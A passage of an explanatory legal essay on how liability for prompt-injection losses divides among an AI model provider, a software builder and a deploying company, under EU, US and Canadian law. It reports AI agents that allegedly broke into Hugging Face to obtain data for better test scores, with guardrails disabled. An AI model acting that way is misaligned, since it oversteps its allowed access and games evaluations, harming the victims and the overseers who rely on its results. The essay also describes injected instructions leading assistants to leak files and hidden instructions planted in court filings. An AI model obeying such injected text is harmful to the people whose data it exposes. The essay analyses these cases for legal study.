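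Several of the directive's rules would make such a claim hard to resist. A manufacturer can't use a criminal's part in the damage to reduce what it owes, and it can't use a contract to exclude her claim. A defence exists for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but researchers published this flaw in 2022, and the defence doesn't cover a defect that could be found but not fixed.

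She would still have to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A court might consider an assistant defective if it can delete everything without confirmation, but a model that follows the instructions in one hostile email in 500 is much less clearly defective.

If the stolen file contains personal data, the GDPR provides another way to recover losses. The customer company is normally the "controller" because it decides how to use the data. The software firm is its "processor", and the model provider may be a further processor. People whose data is in the file can seek compensation from any of them that is responsible for the damage, and one that pays in full can recover the others' shares. A processor is liable only if it broke its own GDPR duties or departed from the controller's instructions. The software firm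 is also liable to the customer company for the data protection failures of processors it has hired. The GDPR comes closer than any of the other EU laws to placing the loss on the party that caused it, but it doesn't cover the client's merger plans.

### Care, defects and unfair security in the United States

The United States has no equivalent set of federal laws, so the client would rely mainly on its contract with the company and on general liability law. In *Prompt Injection*, written for the law firm Foley & Lardner, Millendorf (2026) says it is unclear whether failing to test for injection would lead to liability under negligence, product liability or some future law.

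In a negligence claim, the client has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, fell short of that duty and thereby caused the loss. California's general rule, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises in an analysis of an AI bill, makes people responsible for injuries due to their "want of ordinary care or skill". In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed carelessness as a comparison. A party is careless if it leaves out a precaution when

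B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. With the invented figures from the earlier example, a builder's controls cost $2,000 a year and prevent $16,000 in expected losses, so leaving them out would be careless. The same comparison would excuse a model provider from spending $10 million on a fix that prevented only $4 million in losses.

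The software firm might not escape liability by showing that most of its competitors give their assistants the same powers. Hand rejected a similar defence in a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges after missing a storm warning because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but he held that a whole industry can fall below reasonable care. The stranger's crime wouldn't necessarily protect the firm either, because courts can hold a defendant liable for failing to guard against a crime it should have foreseen.

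A bigger obstacle is that many US courts reject negligence claims for purely financial losses unless the parties had some special relationship. The client never dealt with the firm or the model provider, so this rule tends to leave the client with a contract claim against the customer company.

Product liability mostly covers physical injury and property damage, so it wouldn't cover the $5 million either. Courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother alleged that a company's chatbots were responsible for her son's suicide. The court let her product liability claims proceed despite the objection that the chatbot was a service, according to Loughran and Jones in *Artificial intelligence on trial*, an analysis for Moody's. The court didn't find the chatbot defective in that ruling.

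If an injection caused physical harm, perhaps through a home robot, courts in many states would ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design. This test favours model providers, since nobody has designed a general-purpose model that is immune to injection. It favours builders less, because they can choose from several safer published designs.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose poor security is unfair to consumers. By statute, the practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Harm from a hidden instruction fits the requirement that consumers can't reasonably avoid it well, because the user never sees the instruction. In 2015, a federal appeals court confirmed in a case against the Wyndham hotel group that the FTC can use this power over cybersecurity.

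The FTC can also act when a company misrepresents its security. In 2003 it accused the clothing company Guess of promising to protect customers' data while leaving its website open to SQL injection. A vendor that advertises a secure assistant without limiting the assistant's tools could face a similar complaint. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, from the campaign group EPIC, says that "No law has an AI exemption", but that doesn't settle how a particular law applies.

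FTC action might change how the firm builds its assistant, but it probably wouldn't repay the client. The agency protects consumers, and in 2021 the Supreme Court held that the main provision it had used to win refunds in court doesn't authorise them. The FTC has other, slower ways of obtaining money.

Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts reads this as moving accountability to the people who built, modified or deployed the system. In the email example, the statute's wording covers the model provider, the software firm and the customer company.

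The section does little to divide the loss between the software firm and the model provider. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence of other people's fault. The software firm would argue that a stranger gave the order and that the provider's model should have ignored it. The section expressly allows this argument, which doesn't require the firm to claim that the model acted on its own.

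### The nearest court cases

No court appears to have allocated a loss from prompt injection among the companies that supplied and used a system, but courts have punished people who attempted it. In July 2026, Matthew Elliott, representing himself in a Connecticut case, hid an instruction to AI readers in tiny white type. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* reports that the judge required him to file on paper from then on, even though the court used no AI to review filings. Bush and Gray (2026) describe the ruling in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* as apparently the first US decision to sanction an injection aimed at a court.

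A Brazilian labour court had fined two lawyers about $16,000 in May for a similar attempt, which the court's AI system caught. In both cases the attacker was identifiable and already before the court, and nobody had lost anything, so neither judge had to decide whether a builder or a model provider should pay.

In *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, a lawyer's guide for solicitors, Smith (2026) adds that vendors he consulted openly accept that no system can certify a document as free of injections. A buyer who received a clear warning of this will struggle to argue in a later claim that the vendor misled it, and a client may ask why the buyer went ahead anyway.

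Three other disputes concern who is responsible for an AI system's conduct. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages. No attacker caused the error, and no supplier was a party to the case. The decision, which doesn't bind other courts, supports holding a company liable to its own customers, but the tribunal did not decide what the company could then recover from others.

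In June 2026, a court in Munich held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries it shows above search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. Google had trained the model, built the product and deployed it, and no attacker was involved, so the court had no reason to divide responsibility. If someone planted an instruction on a web page that made Google publish a false accusation, this reasoning would probably still favour the injured person, though Google could argue that the attacker's involvement changes the case.

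The third dispute concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the non-profit alleges OpenAI's staff caused the unauthorised access knowingly or "in willful blindness", and that the company had disabled cyber guardrails for its agents. The suit relies on California's computer crime and unfair competition laws, and on section 1714.46. OpenAI calls it "completely without merit".

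Even if the non-profit won everything it asked for, the ruling wouldn't settle who bears the loss in the email example. Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports that the non-profit seeks a court order but no damages, and that Hugging Face isn't a party. The complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), calls OpenAI "both the developer and deployer". It doesn't allege that an outsider's text hijacked the agents, which attacked Hugging Face to get data that would help them score better in a test.

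Florida's attorney general has also asked a court to restrain OpenAI's development of new models, citing the same attack among others, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. This request is also meant to prevent future harm. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

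### Treating the assistant like an employee

Security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose that the law treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company is liable for errors in summaries written by people it hires, and it is bound by contracts its representatives sign. If companies had no such liability for software doing the same work, they would have a reason to replace people with software just to avoid responsibility.

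In the email example, this rule would make the customer company liable to its client. That is convenient for the client, which has a contract with the company and may not know which model the assistant uses. The rule also gives the company a reason to keep its most sensitive folders out of the assistant's reach.

The comparison with an employee is harder to apply when a stranger has deceived the AI assistant. Employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but a court might find that a human assistant who sent the plans to a very convincing impostor had taken reasonable care and so done nothing wrong. A court would need an equivalent standard for software. If it compared the AI assistant with a careful person, the company would often lose, because a careful person wouldn't obey an instruction in a stranger's email to send out a confidential file.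 If it compared the assistant with the best software available, a company that had bought a good product might not be liable in negligence. If the company had promised confidentiality without conditions, the client could rely on the contract instead.

A stronger objection is that the rule lets suppliers avoid responsibility. A company that pays its client $5 million and recovers $40,000 gets almost nothing from the firm that built the assistant or the provider that trained its model. OpenAI's terms make customers responsible for what its agents do, so a rule meant to stop companies from blaming their AI could also help suppliers shift responsibility to their customers.

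Schneier and Sanders could reply that companies facing this liability will demand better terms or refuse to buy. They cite Visa, which is working with OpenAI on agents that make purchases, and ask why anyone would trust such a system if Visa won't take responsibility for unwanted purchases. They also accept that liability may make many current uses of agents commercially unworkable. Market pressure may work on a company like Visa, whose business depends on trust, but it works less well when a small firm buys from a model provider whose competitors offer similar liability caps.

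Insurance doesn't fully solve this. An insurer could pay the customer company and then pursue the software firm, but it would normally have only the company's rights, so the $40,000 cap would apply to the insurer too.

The rule would be fairer if a deployer that paid a victim could recover from its suppliers according to their share of the fault. The GDPR already allows roughly this for personal data. For other losses, the right to recover would need to override the caps and indemnities in standard contracts, or suppliers would exclude it.

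### What would settle the allocation

The most useful case would come from an outsider like the client, because it never agreed to arbitration. The client would sue the customer company, the software firm and the model provider together after an injection had caused a measurable loss. The court would have to decide whether the firm and the provider owed the client any duty of care, and which precautions each of them should have taken.

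A ruling on those points wouldn't settle who pays in the end. If the court ordered the model provider to pay $2 million, the provider could demand that amount from the firm under its indemnity. The court, or an arbitrator in a later dispute, would then have to decide whether a provider can use standard terms to pass on the cost of its own carelessness. If it can, builders that can afford to pay will bear most of the loss, however courts divide the fault.

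Legislators could settle this more quickly and for more companies. They could require the deploying organisation to pay the outsider first, give it a right to recover from each supplier in proportion to that supplier's fault, and forbid standard terms that remove this right. EU regulators could help courts apply such a rule by deciding whether "known exploitable vulnerabilities" include a route from a stranger's email to a confidential file. If regulators decide that such a route is included, a software firm that had left it open would find it hard to deny its share of the fault.
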